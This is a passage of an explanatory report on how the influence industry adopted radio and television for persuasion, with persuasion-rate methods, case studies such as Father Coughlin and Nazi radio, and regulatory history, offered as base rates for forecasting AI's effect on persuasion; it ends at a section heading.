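# What the influence industry's past use of new media predicts for AI

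## The influence industry and how its record can be measured

The influence industry consists of the firms and consultants who earn money by changing what people buy, believe or vote for. It includes advertising agencies, campaign consultants, data brokers, public relations firms and covert operators who run fake accounts for clients. For about a century, these businesses have sold each new medium as a better way to reach people, from radio and television to computerised mailing lists, the telephone, email, online advertising and now artificial intelligence (AI). Each time, some observers predicted that the new medium would give persuaders unprecedented power over the public. Predictions about AI sound much like the earlier ones, which is a good reason to check how those turned out. Doing so requires defining success, because a consultant and a political scientist may mean quite different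 things when they say a tool "worked".

### Who belongs to the industry

In the *Routledge Handbook of the Influence Industry*, Briant and Bakir define the industry broadly. They include both messages and the infrastructure behind them, such as data-driven profiling, and cover commercial, political, national security and government work. Gates (2026), reviewing the handbook, highlights its chapter on "digital influence mercenaries", who carry out malicious online work for profit.

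Tactical Tech's *The Influence Industry Project* describes the Berlin nonprofit's open database of the political part of this trade, which launched in 2022 and lists more than 500 companies. For The Influence Industry Project's *Pay to Win*, researchers spent three months reading over 800 sources on 500 firms that had worked with political parties in more than 30 countries, and sorted what the firms sold into 35 services. Most of these fall under three headings: "asset" (gathering data on voters), "intelligence" (using the data to decide what to say to whom) and "influence" (delivering the message). The credit-data company Experian, for instance, sold data to parties in Britain, the United States and Brazil, while Goodluck Jonathan, the former president of Nigeria, used the firm Silon Concepts to send bulk voice messages launching his election campaign.

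The map's makers acknowledge that it has gaps. Firms open, close and change their names, and vendors relabel old practices, as when they began calling "data-driven" services AI-enhanced. Official spending records fill few of these gaps. In countries that require parties to declare their spending, the invoices often show very little about what a firm did, according to Global Voices' *Private firms profiting from your vote*.

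Politics is a small part of the influence industry. Political advertisers in the United States spent more than $12 billion in the 2025–26 election cycle, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). The research company WARC Media forecasts that worldwide spending on all advertising will reach $1.34 trillion in 2026 alone (*Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution*, Podnews, 2026). Most new persuasion tools therefore have a far larger market in selling goods than in political campaigns.

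### How vendors earn their money, and why they oversell

Political consultants in the United States mostly get paid whether or not the client wins. *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2017) cites a survey in which about 54 percent of consultants often charged a percentage of what the client spent and 44 percent often charged a flat fee. About 35 percent often took a victory bonus, but only 6 percent often worked for a fee that depended on winning.

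Political consultants customarily earn a 15 percent commission on broadcast airtime. Clients can bargain it down, to as little as 4.5 percent in presidential races, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. At the full rate, a consultant earns $1.5 million on a $10 million television budget, and gives up $300,000 by advising the candidate to move $2 million of it to door-to-door canvassing. The political scientist Adam Sheingate told Marketplace, for *Why politicians still run so many TV ads* (2015), that television was the most lucrative part of the business for consultants. A veteran of the trade conceded in Campaigns & Elections' *The Problem When Ad Budgets Get Too Big* that under percentage pay "there is no incentive to keep media expenditures down".

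Martin and Peskowitz tried to measure how much the middlemen keep by comparing congressional candidates' payments to 297 media firms from 2010 to 2014 with the estimated cost of the candidates' broadcast advertising. Candidates paid $1.41 to $1.44 for each $1 of airtime. Political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections and often have looser oversight, paid $2.51 to $2.69. These gaps cover staff and production as well as profit, and some of the money may have bought cable television spots, which the airtime data left out.

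When a new medium appears, firms compete again over who collects the commission. In Campaigns & Elections' *It's an All Out Commission War*, a digital consultant recalled races in which either the television firm or the digital firm could have bought the ads that run before online videos. He said the television consultant would have got the deal if he hadn't secured it first. Commissions therefore give specialists in a new tool a reason to praise it, and give established firms a reason either to doubt it or to start selling it themselves.

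Clients cannot easily check the praise. An election has many causes, and nobody can rerun it without the consultant. Most firms serve several campaigns per cycle and know far more than any one candidate. Martin and Peskowitz argue that this makes it hard for the candidate to tell expertise from self-interest. Vendors often do not know what works either. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals were no better than ordinary people at predicting which of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues would sway voters.

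The influence industry has long oversold its methods. Public relations directors of the 1950s boasted that "scientific methods take the guesswork out of politics", according to Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, quoted in The Influence Industry Project's *The History of Industry Mediation in Campaigns*. Cambridge Analytica made similar sales claims in the 2010s. Some things limit overselling. Firms want repeat business, and Martin and Peskowitz found that markups were lower in close races and, in their most demanding comparison, fell by about 38 percent once a candidate had run before. Still, a sales brochure is poor evidence of a tool's effect on voters, though it is better evidence that the tool was on sale, which helps date its adoption.

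### Base rates and reference classes

A builder tells a family that their new kitchen will take three weeks, but eight of ten neighbours who had the same work done say it took more than six weeks. Those ten kitchens are a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from. Eight in ten is the *base rate*, how often something happened in that class. A sensible family starts from the base rate and moves away from it only for a definite reason, such as having a much smaller kitchen.

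The hard part is choosing the reference class, and in persuasion the choice can change a forecast many times over. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence, describes a 1998 experiment in New Haven that tried two ways of getting people to vote. Among the people reached who would not otherwise have voted, door-to-door canvassing got about 16 percent to vote, while mailed cards with the same content got 1 percent. A forecaster who treats an AI chatbot as a kind of canvasser will therefore start from a much higher number than one who treats it as a kind of leaflet, and the historical record alone is not enough to determine which comparison is right.

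### What to measure in each case

Four measures make the cases comparable. *Adoption lag* consists of two figures, the number of years from a technology's commercial availability to its first use by a major campaign and the number of years to its routine use by most campaigns. A single showy experiment can make the first figure short even if most campaigns take much longer to adopt the technology.

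*Measured effect* is the difference a message made, found by comparing people who received it with people who did not. Researchers express it as either a percentage-point effect or a persuasion rate. Where they followed people over time, it also includes decay, the loss of the effect in the days or weeks after exposure.

*Regulatory lag* is the time between the first notable use of a technology in persuasion and the first binding rule aimed at that use. Voluntary industry codes do not count, and neither do general laws, such as those against fraud, that happen to cover the use. Where no such rule exists yet, the lag is still growing, and leaving those cases out of an average would make lawmakers look faster than they are.

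The last measure is the *error of contemporary forecasts*, the difference between what people at the time said a technology would do and what it did. Few of them gave numbers, so the record usually shows whether a forecast was too high or too low, but not by exactly how much. Forecasts of use and forecasts of effect need separate scores, because someone can be right that every campaign will buy a tool but wrong that it will change many votes.

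### The persuasion rate

Studies of persuasion use such different methods and outcomes that their results are hard to compare, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, point out. Their remedy is to report, wherever they can, the share of people whom a message moved among those who received it and were not already convinced:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in percent.
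- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group (T) and the control group (C) who did what the message asked.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message.
- y0 is the share who would have done it if nobody had received the message.

Suppose a television channel favours one party. In towns whose cable service carries the channel, 60 percent of people watch it and the party wins 52 percent of the vote. In similar towns whose cable service doesn't carry it, 20 percent watch it by other means and the party wins 50 percent. Exposure is therefore 40 points higher in the first group of towns and the party's vote share is 2 points higher, a ratio of 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. At that ratio, 49 percent would have voted for the party without the channel, which leaves 51 percent to persuade. Dividing 0.05 by 0.51 gives a persuasion rate of about 9.8 percent.

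The 49 percent (y0) comes from the same data. The control towns' 50 percent already includes some votes won by the channel, since a fifth of people there watch it. Subtracting those votes gives y0 = yC − eC × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) = 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.49. When researchers cannot observe y0, they often use yC instead. Here that would give a result of 10 percent, and the difference is too small to matter. The difference grows when many people in the control group have also seen the message.

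A percentage-point effect answers a different question. It averages over everybody in the treated group, including those whom the message never reached and those who agreed with it from the start. The 2009 version of the survey gives three cases of partisan news and voting in which the two measures part company:

| News source | Effect on vote share (percentage points) | Persuasion rate (percent) |
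|---|---|---|
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| *The Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | 11.2 | 20.0 |

By points, the newspaper looks 28 times as powerful as Fox News. By persuasion rate it is less than twice as powerful, and most of the rest is a matter of how many people each source reached. (The newspaper figure also rests on what people told a survey about their vote, in an experiment that found no consistent effect on most of its other measures.)

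A high persuasion rate can also go with a tiny change in the result. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the treatment group received it, and 80 percent of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 50 percent. Similarly, a message that persuades 10 percent of the unconvinced but reaches only one voter in twenty in an evenly split electorate shifts the vote by a quarter of a percentage point. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how many people the message reached and how many already agreed.

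The rate also has weaknesses. Its formula assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everyone. If the people newly reached are harder or easier to convince than the rest, or were less favourable to begin with, the estimate will be wrong. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2023) shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) states another condition, that the message drives nobody away. If it does drive some people away, a gain of 2 points may combine 6 points won and 4 lost, and the simple difference will understate how many people the message moved.

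### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised field experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a real message in ordinary life, then record what people do. Because the groups are random, a difference between them too large to be due to chance must come from the message. The method is nearly as old as broadcasting. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study from the 1920s by Harold Gosnell, who sent 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and sent 2,700 others nothing. Registration was 42 percent in the first group and 33 percent in the second.

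Small effects are much harder to detect. In an experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, people assigned to see a retailer's ads bought 3 percent more than the others, but the difference could still have been due to chance. A further analysis of those who had seen the ads did find an effect. So a null result in a field experiment may mean that the ad failed, or that people's purchases vary too much for the experiment to detect its effect.

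Survey experiments avoid the problem by showing a message to paid or volunteer respondents and immediately asking how they would vote. They are cheap enough for researchers to compare hundreds of ads. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments run by the testing company Swayable, covering 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 races below the presidential level, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

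These are close to best-case figures for an ad. Everyone in the treatment group saw it without the distractions of ordinary viewing and answered the question straight afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field. Their archive's great strength is that it is complete, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. However, it covers only Democratic and left-leaning clients. Three of the eight authors worked for Swayable, which matters when weighing the paper's suggestion that campaigns might do well to put over 10 percent of their media budgets into testing ads.

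For older media, the best available method is often a natural experiment, in which an accident of history or geography exposes some people to a message but not others much like them. The Fox News estimate compares 9,256 towns. Cable companies had added the channel in some of them by 2000 but not in others, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local politics. Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time* describes another design, which compares neighbouring counties in different television markets, where residents see different numbers of campaign ads. Natural experiments let researchers study real votes on a large scale, but the method depends on the two sets of places having been alike beforehand, which researchers can test but not prove.

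Plain correlations between advertising and sales are weaker evidence than any of these. They often show large effects, but companies tend to advertise most when they expect to sell most. Experiments have found weaker effects. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising by market in the early 1960s, sales rose both where it spent more and where it spent less, and the firm cut its advertising in most markets. Many of these early trials were not properly randomized, so each proves little on its own. DellaVigna and Gentzkow nevertheless find the weak results striking, since the obvious biases would have made advertising look more effective than it was.

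### How the cases were chosen, and what that leaves out

The past cases are radio, television spots, subliminal advertising, mailing lists (with telephone calls and email), online microtargeting, and fake accounts. Each was on sale to advertisers or campaigns, and each is documented well enough to show when it was used, how the law responded and what people expected of it. These criteria favour famous technologies, because one that a few campaigns bought and then dropped has no written history, no law about it and probably no experiments testing it.

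Leaving out forgotten failures can change a base rate a lot. If five of six remembered technologies became routine, the adoption rate is 83 percent, but adding four forgotten failures lowers it to 50 percent. Adoption lags will also look too short, because a tool that nobody adopted has no lag to record. Measured effects are probably too high, because researchers study what seems to matter and journals prefer positive findings to null results. Famous technologies also attract lawmakers and alarmed commentators, so the record probably over-represents both quick regulation and exaggerated forecasts. Including subliminal advertising, a famous failure, corrects for the omission only slightly.

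Press coverage does not track success either. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, looked at campaigns that tried novel AI tools in 2024. One was Shamaine Daniels's campaign in Pennsylvania, which used a fully synthetic robocaller. The campaigns the council singled out all got wide media attention but lost.

The bias may run the other way for covert work. Outsiders learn mainly of the fake-account operations that get caught, which may be the clumsy ones. The record is also heavily American, because the United States publishes unusually detailed campaign spending data and American academics have run many of the experiments. Half a dozen cases with these faults can support a rough starting point for a forecast about AI, with wide margins of error.

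## Radio in the 1920s to 1940s

Radio was the first medium that could carry one voice into millions of homes at once, and both main American parties were paying to use it within four years of the first regular broadcasts. The evidence of its effects is good for such an early period, because economists have worked out which places could receive particular stations in the 1930s and compared that with how those places voted.

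### From election returns to paid programmes

KDKA, a Pittsburgh station owned by the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, began regular broadcasting on 2 November 1920 with the results of that day's presidential election. Advertising followed in 1922, when the New York station WEAF sold airtime to a property company to advertise apartments. In 1924 stations broadcast both party conventions, both parties bought airtime, and President Calvin Coolidge spoke on the eve of the vote over a coast-to-coast chain of stations. Major campaigns therefore first used radio four years after regular broadcasting began.

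Radio took about eight years to become a routine campaign tool. National networks appeared in 1926 and 1927, and the two parties together spent roughly $1 million on radio in the 1928 contest between Herbert Hoover and Al Smith. Paid programmes were a normal part of presidential campaigns from then on. Smaller campaigns probably adopted radio later, since only about 40 percent of American families owned a set by 1930, compared with about 80 percent by 1940.

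Most of these early programmes were speeches. Advertising men wanted something livelier, and in 1936 the Republicans put one of them, Hill Blackett, in charge of their publicity. His team produced short announcements and dramatised sketches attacking the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic relief and reform policies. NBC and CBS refused to carry the sketches, so the party placed them on individual stations.

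### Campaigns, Inc. and the defeat of Upton Sinclair

Clem Whitaker, a former newspaper reporter, and Leone Baxter, who managed a small-town chamber of commerce, turned such techniques into a business. California State Archives' *Campaigns, Inc* describes their first campaign, in 1933, which defended a state water and power project against a referendum forced by a utility company. With less than $40,000, they produced advertisements, editorials, cartoons, news releases and radio scripts, and won by 33,603 votes. They then set up Campaigns, Inc. Troka's (2009) *Inventory of the Whitaker & Baxter Campaigns, Inc. Records* calls it the country's first political campaign management firm.

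When George Hatfield, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of California, approached Whitaker and Baxter in 1934, they agreed to work for him only if they controlled the whole campaign, including strategy, advertising, publicity and money. Until then, party leaders had run campaigns and hired press agents, advertising firms and speechwriters as needed.

The larger fight that year was over the governorship. Upton Sinclair, a novelist and former Socialist, had won the Democratic nomination with a plan to end poverty in the state. Whitaker and Baxter produced propaganda for the California League Against Sinclairism, and their methods included quoting him out of context, according to WNYC Studios' *World's First Political Consulting Firm*. MGM, the film studio headed by the state Republican chairman, Louis B. Mayer, contributed fake newsreels in which actors played tramps on their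 way to California to live off Sinclair's promises. According to *How Hollywood producers created the first conservative political attack ads* (Mitchell, 2022), the third newsreel set off disturbances in cinemas, and the MGM producer Irving Thalberg later admitted to guests at a party that he had made the films.

Radio had a smaller part. The advertising agency Lord & Thomas wrote serial dramas against Sinclair, and Mitchell told WNYC Studios that this was the first campaign to be turned over to advertising people, with attack ads on both radio and screen. But in June 1934, almost fourteen years after KDKA's first broadcast, Whitaker still expected newspaper advertising to be "by far the largest expenditure" in Hatfield's campaign, according to his memorandum in the California State Archives.

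Sinclair lost to the unpopular Republican governor, Frank Merriam, by 37 percent to 48 percent, with 13 percent going to a third candidate. Mitchell thinks the newsreels "helped kill" his candidacy. They may have, but most of the state's press also opposed Sinclair, Roosevelt declined to endorse him, and nobody can separate these causes now. The firm's later record is another reason not to give its methods too much credit. Troka notes that in 1938 its candidates for governor and lieutenant governor both lost, Hatfield in his own party's primary. It did better with ballot measures. In 1939 it opposed a pension scheme that a Los Angeles radio personality had started and that backers advertised on the air, and voters rejected it by almost two to one.

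Competitors were slow to copy the full-service model. *Formative Years of Political Consulting in America, 1934–2000* (2012) dates the start of political consulting to Whitaker and Baxter but its maturity to the 1960s. Campaigns adopted radio far faster than they adopted specialist firms.

### Father Coughlin's listeners

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, was the most persuasive political broadcaster of the 1930s, as far as anyone has measured. He began broadcasting from near Detroit in 1926 and turned from religion to politics when the Depression came. CBS carried his programme in 1930 and dropped it a year later, so he bought time from individual stations and built his own network. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) puts his weekly audience at 30 million.

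Coughlin at first supported Roosevelt, but by 1936 he was calling him a liar and a tool of bankers and communists, and had helped found the Union Party to run against him. Wang found in the transcripts that about 66 percent of Coughlin's references to Roosevelt in 1933 were favourable and none were hostile. In 1936 almost 80 percent were hostile and none were favourable.

Wang's method uses differences in reception caused by hills. Comparing all places with strong and weak reception would mislead, because the transmitters stood in or near big cities, which differed politically from the countryside. Engineering software uses the location, frequency and power of Coughlin's transmitters to predict the signal each county received, and the signal it would have received if the ground in between had been perfectly smooth. The analysis compares counties within the same state, holding constant the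 smooth-ground signal and the county's own terrain, population and past votes. The remaining differences in reception come largely from accidents such as a ridge between the transmitter and the county. These differences had no clear relation to how counties voted from 1920 to 1932, before Coughlin turned on Roosevelt. Exposure to network stations that did not carry him also had no clear effect in 1936.

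Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 percentage points lower where exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely counties differed). That estimate covers 1,978 counties and excludes the South, where Coughlin had no stations. Including the South lowers the estimate to 1.4 points and makes it too imprecise to rule out zero. Comparisons of neighbouring counties with nearly identical smooth-ground signals give estimates between 1.0 and 2.1 points. About two points is a fair summary, but the true figure could be closer to one.

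Most of the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republican, Alf Landon. The Union Party's William Lemke made clear gains only in areas with many Catholics. Coughlin had promised to deliver nine million votes for Lemke or leave the air, but Lemke received fewer than 900,000. Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states.

To get a persuasion rate, Wang also needed to know how many extra people a stronger signal turned into listeners. A Gallup poll of April 1938 had asked whether people listened to Coughlin regularly before the 1936 election, and a signal one standard deviation stronger went with 12.1 percentage points more regular listeners. The calculation has two steps:

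- 2.4 / 12.1 = 0.198, the fall in Roosevelt's vote per additional listener.
- 0.198 / 0.707 = 0.281, where 0.707 is Wang's estimate of the share who would have voted for Roosevelt had Coughlin not been on the air.

About 28 percent of the listeners who would otherwise have backed Roosevelt turned against him because of Coughlin. In heavily Catholic counties, the rate was 38.3 percent. The standard error on the 28 percent estimate is 8.9 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 46 percent.

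The 70.7 percent figure is hard to believe. Roosevelt won 58.4 percent in these counties, so that figure implies that Coughlin reduced his share by 12 points. At 2.4 points per standard deviation, winning those points back would take a drop in signal large enough to remove about twice as many regular listeners as Coughlin had. The error has little effect on the persuasion rate, which rises to about 31 percent if Coughlin reduced Roosevelt's share by 6 points instead. The listening data are a bigger weakness because they rely on people's memories from more than a year earlier and link listeners to signal strength only by state.

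Places with good reception of Coughlin's broadcasts in 1936 also gave Roosevelt less support in 1940 and 1944, and the gap in Democratic votes faded slowly over the next quarter-century. The broadcasts became openly antisemitic in the late 1930s, and they appear to have helped the pro-Nazi German-American Bund spread. Cities with exposure one standard deviation higher were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to have a Bund branch in 1940, when only about 6 percent of the cities studied had one. Exposure was not clearly related to where the Bund's predecessor was located in 1934, which makes it less likely that Coughlin's stations happened to serve places already drawn to Nazism.

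### German radio under two governments

Germany offers a rarer comparison, because broadcasts from the same transmitters went from opposing the Nazis to promoting them within weeks. Broadcasting began there in 1923, and in the election of May 1924 five parties received 15 minutes of airtime each, when the country had only 16,000 subscribers. A 1926 regulation banned political content, but in 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, began using radio to argue its own case. It kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air until Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the election that March, Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times.

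*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception. Much of Germany is too flat for Wang's method, so the study also relied on distance from transmitters and controlled for population, past voting and distance from the nearest large city. This leaves more room for hidden differences between districts to bias the results. The design is more credible because signal strength had no significant relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was apolitical, and because its effect changed direction when the content did.

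Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent, and 41.0 percent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 percent. The persuasion rates were 36.8 percent for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' in 1933 (Wang lists the second as 8.9 percent). Both rates assume that four voters listened per subscription. Adena and colleagues suggest that the Nazis' rate was lower because their campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

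Later in the decade, radio's effect depended heavily on where people lived. Adena and colleagues measured popular antisemitism by letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and by deportations of Jews before 1942, which often began with a denunciation by a neighbour. On average, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger raised each by a little over 20 percent. The researchers then separated cities by whether Jews had been massacred there during the Black Death, which they took as a sign of long-standing hatred. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, stronger reception was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

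Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to distrust the regime. That is plausible, but a massacre six centuries earlier is an indirect measure of what people believed in the 1930s, and the average city sent fewer than two letters. They found no significant effect of radio, in either direction, on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials largely organised. When prior attitudes are measured by votes for an antisemitic party in 1924, radio also worked much better where people already agreed with it. The evidence that attitudes shaped the response is therefore stronger than the evidence that the propaganda backfired.

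### What a monopoly or a new voice adds

*From the Pulpit to the Polls* (McRae, 2025) applied Wang's method to a modern American network, Salem, and produced a much lower estimate. Salem combined Christian teaching with conservative talk and grew from 18 stations in 1992 to 34 in 1996. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the Republican presidential vote by about 0.8 percentage points, or about 1.25 in the most evangelical quarter of counties. The persuasion rate was 3.0 percent, with a standard error of 1.4. Two other evangelical networks with less party politics in their programmes had no significant effect. The Salem result is less certain because the network's later signal also had a marginally significant association with Republican gains between 1980 and 1984, before the expansion.

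| Broadcasts | Message | Persuasion rate (percent) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| German government radio, 1930 | Don't vote for extremist parties | 36.8 | Adena and colleagues |
| Father Coughlin, 1936 | Don't vote for Roosevelt | 28.1 | Wang |
| Nazi radio, 1933 | Vote for the Nazis | 9.8 | Adena and colleagues |
| Salem, 1992–96 | Vote Republican | 3.0 | McRae |

Radio's newness and the lack of competition may explain only part of the difference in influence between Coughlin and Salem's hosts. In *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang told the American Economic Association that there were few speakers like Coughlin in the early days of radio. Salem's hosts competed with television and hundreds of other stations. But Coughlin also had a remarkable voice, a priest's authority and an audience desperate for an explanation of the Depression, while many of Salem's listeners were already Republicans.

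But the two highest rates are both for messages *against* someone. A listener can act on such a message by choosing any other party or by staying at home, whereas a message in favour of a party leaves only one way to comply. The arithmetic differs too. The German figure for 1930 counts only people who would otherwise have voted for an extremist party, and since they were a minority, a modest loss of votes becomes a high rate. The highest rate in Wang's list of earlier studies, 65 percent for the Russian television channel NTV in 1999, is also for a message against a party, in that case the government's. (An older calculation for NTV gave a much lower rate.)

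In a like-for-like comparison, the Nazis' 9.8 percent is about three times Salem's rate and slightly below the 11.6 percent found for Fox News in 2000, which had plenty of competition. So controlling every transmitter in the country did not produce an unusual persuasion rate. The main advantage of that control was probably that nobody could reply. When two sides reach the same audience, their gains partly cancel out, but a monopolist keeps whatever it wins. It is harder to tell how much novelty adds, because Coughlin differed from Salem in so many other ways. A forecaster could reasonably assume that a new and trusted voice has a few times the usual effect, but should not start from 28 percent for an ordinary campaign.

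### Fears of all-powerful propaganda

Many people between the wars believed that propaganda could do far more than this. Governments had used it on a huge scale in the First World War, and the political scientist Harold Lasswell concluded in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) that it was among the most powerful instruments of the modern world. Propagandists encouraged this belief. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that his party could not have taken power without radio, although it had won 37.3 percent of the vote in July 1932 after a campaign in which its representatives appeared on the air only three times.

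In 1937 a group of American scholars founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis to teach the public to resist propaganda. It taught schools and discussion groups to spot seven devices, including name-calling, the "plain folks" appeal and the bandwagon, and in 1939 it published a study of Coughlin's speeches. It closed in 1942, after the United States entered the war. The institute never showed that its lessons worked, though Wang found that Coughlin had less effect in counties where more people could read.

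The most famous evidence for radio's power is the mass panic that newspapers reported the day after CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds* on 30 October 1938. The play described a Martian invasion through fictional news bulletins. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people heard it and that about a million of them were frightened. The historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have since argued that the panic was mostly a newspaper invention. A telephone survey that evening found only about 2 percent of respondents listening to the play, and newspapers had a motive to portray radio as dangerous because they were losing advertising to it. Some listeners were frightened, but even on Cantril's figures most of the audience knew the play was fiction.

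Systematic evidence dates from the 1940 election, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. They published the results as *The People's Choice* (1944). About half of the people had decided by May how to vote and never changed their minds. Only about 8 percent switched from one party to the other during the campaign. People mostly listened to their own side, so propaganda chiefly strengthened existing loyalties. Many of those who changed their minds credited friends and family more than radio or newspapers.

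For decades, scholars cited this study as proof that the media have minimal effects. That conclusion was also too strong, though it was closer to the truth than the earlier fear of an all-powerful medium, which was wrong by a wide margin. Lazarsfeld's team followed one county through a campaign in which both parties were on the air, and had no comparison group without radio. The study can therefore show that the whole campaign converted few people, but not what a single broadcaster such as Coughlin added. His effect of roughly two points is too small to detect reliably among 600 people, yet large enough to decide a close election.

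### The equal-opportunities rule

Congress regulated political radio quickly. The Radio Act of 1927 required a station that let one legally qualified candidate broadcast to offer "equal opportunities" to every other candidate for the same office, and barred it from censoring what they said. Stations could still refuse all candidates. Because the rule guaranteed equal terms but not equal time, a candidate who could not match a rival's spending got less airtime. A separate provision required stations to announce when someone had paid for a programme. Congress carried both rules into the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator.

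The regulatory lag was three years, counting from the 1924 campaign. It was this short in large part because Congress had to pass a radio law anyway. Stations were drowning out each other's signals, and a court had ruled in 1926 that the government lacked the power to stop them. Members of Congress were also candidates, so they had an obvious interest in preventing hostile station owners from shutting them out.

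The rule covered only candidates. It gave Roosevelt no right to answer Coughlin, who was not one, and it would not have given Sinclair a right to answer a drama written by an advertising agency. The broadcasting industry dealt with Coughlin itself. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code against selling airtime for controversial opinions, and by 1940 almost no station would carry him. No binding rule covered such programmes until 1949, when the FCC's Fairness Doctrine required stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The lag for paid opinion from non-candidates was therefore nearly two decades. The FCC abolished the doctrine in 1987, a few years before Salem's expansion.

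Germany also regulated radio early, banning political broadcasts in 1926, but its later reforms left fewer people in control of the medium. In the second half of 1932 the government placed the regional stations under the Interior Ministry and ordered a daily hour of official talks. Hitler's government inherited that system a few months later and used it to keep its opponents off the air.

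## Television spots since 1952

American campaigns first used television as they had used radio, to broadcast speeches. In 1952 the Republican presidential candidate, Dwight Eisenhower, ran short advertisements between popular programmes, as the makers of household goods already did. These *spots* became the largest expense in many American campaigns. Researchers have studied their effects with real votes, surveys and one large field experiment, so the evidence is much better than for radio.

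### "Eisenhower Answers America"

Harry Truman reckoned that he travelled 31,000 miles and shook 500,000 hands in his 1948 campaign (Diamond, 1984, *The Spot*). His opponent, Thomas Dewey, rejected television spots as "undignified". The first televised campaign ads ran in a Connecticut Senate race in 1950 (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022, *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*). In 1952, some Texas businessmen asked the New York advertising man Rosser Reeves for a slogan to answer the Democrats' "You never had it so good". Reeves, who had created the M&M's line "melts in your mouth, not in your hands", offered them a whole campaign instead.

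PBS's *From Idea to Ad* describes how Reeves made Eisenhower's television spots. Reeves asked the pollster George Gallup what worried Americans most, and Gallup named corruption in Washington, the cost of living and the war in Korea. Reeves thought an ad should repeat one distinctive claim until people remembered it, so he would have preferred a single theme. But he wrote scripts on all three, each with one question from a voter and one answer from Eisenhower. The answers came from Eisenhower's speeches, which listeners barely remembered, as Reeves had found.

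Eisenhower filmed forty answers in one day, reading from huge cue cards because Reeves didn't want him to wear his glasses. "To think that an old soldier should come to this," he complained. A few days later the crew recruited tourists at Radio City Music Hall, who never met Eisenhower, and filmed them asking the questions while gazing upwards as if at a hero.

Companies that advertised on early television often paid for an entire programme. Reeves saw that a spot just before or after *I Love Lucy* would reach the show's audience for a fraction of the price. The Eisenhower spots ran in the last three weeks of the campaign, most heavily in close states, where local committees raised money for the airtime. Blessing's *From M&M's to Presidential Candidates* gives a budget of $1.5 million, while the Museum of the Moving Image's *1952 Eisenhower VS. Stevenson* puts the spending at nearly $2 million.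 About 17 million households had a television by late 1952, a little over a third of all households.

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, predicted that Americans would be shocked by "such contempt for their intelligence". "This isn't Ivory Soap versus Palmolive," he said. His supporters published the Republicans' plan and asked the FCC to stop it, but the spots ran anyway. Stevenson relied on eighteen half-hour speeches, broadcast at 10:30 at night, which drew mostly people already inclined to vote for him. The speeches often ran too long, and the broadcast faded out while he was still talking. His campaign also bought some crude spots, but he refused to appear in them.

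Eisenhower won 39 of the 48 states, and PBS judges that he would have won easily without the spots. The Democrats still adopted the tactic when Stevenson ran again in 1956. They made finding an advertising agency a priority and used clips from Eisenhower's 1952 spots to attack his record. Both parties have bought spots in every presidential campaign since.

Commercial television began in the United States in July 1941. It took nine years to reach its first Senate race, eleven to reach a presidential campaign and fifteen to become routine in presidential campaigns. Radio had taken four years to reach a presidential campaign and eight to become routine. The Second World War explains much of the difference, because manufacturers stopped making television sets for civilians.

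### A large effect that lasted about a week

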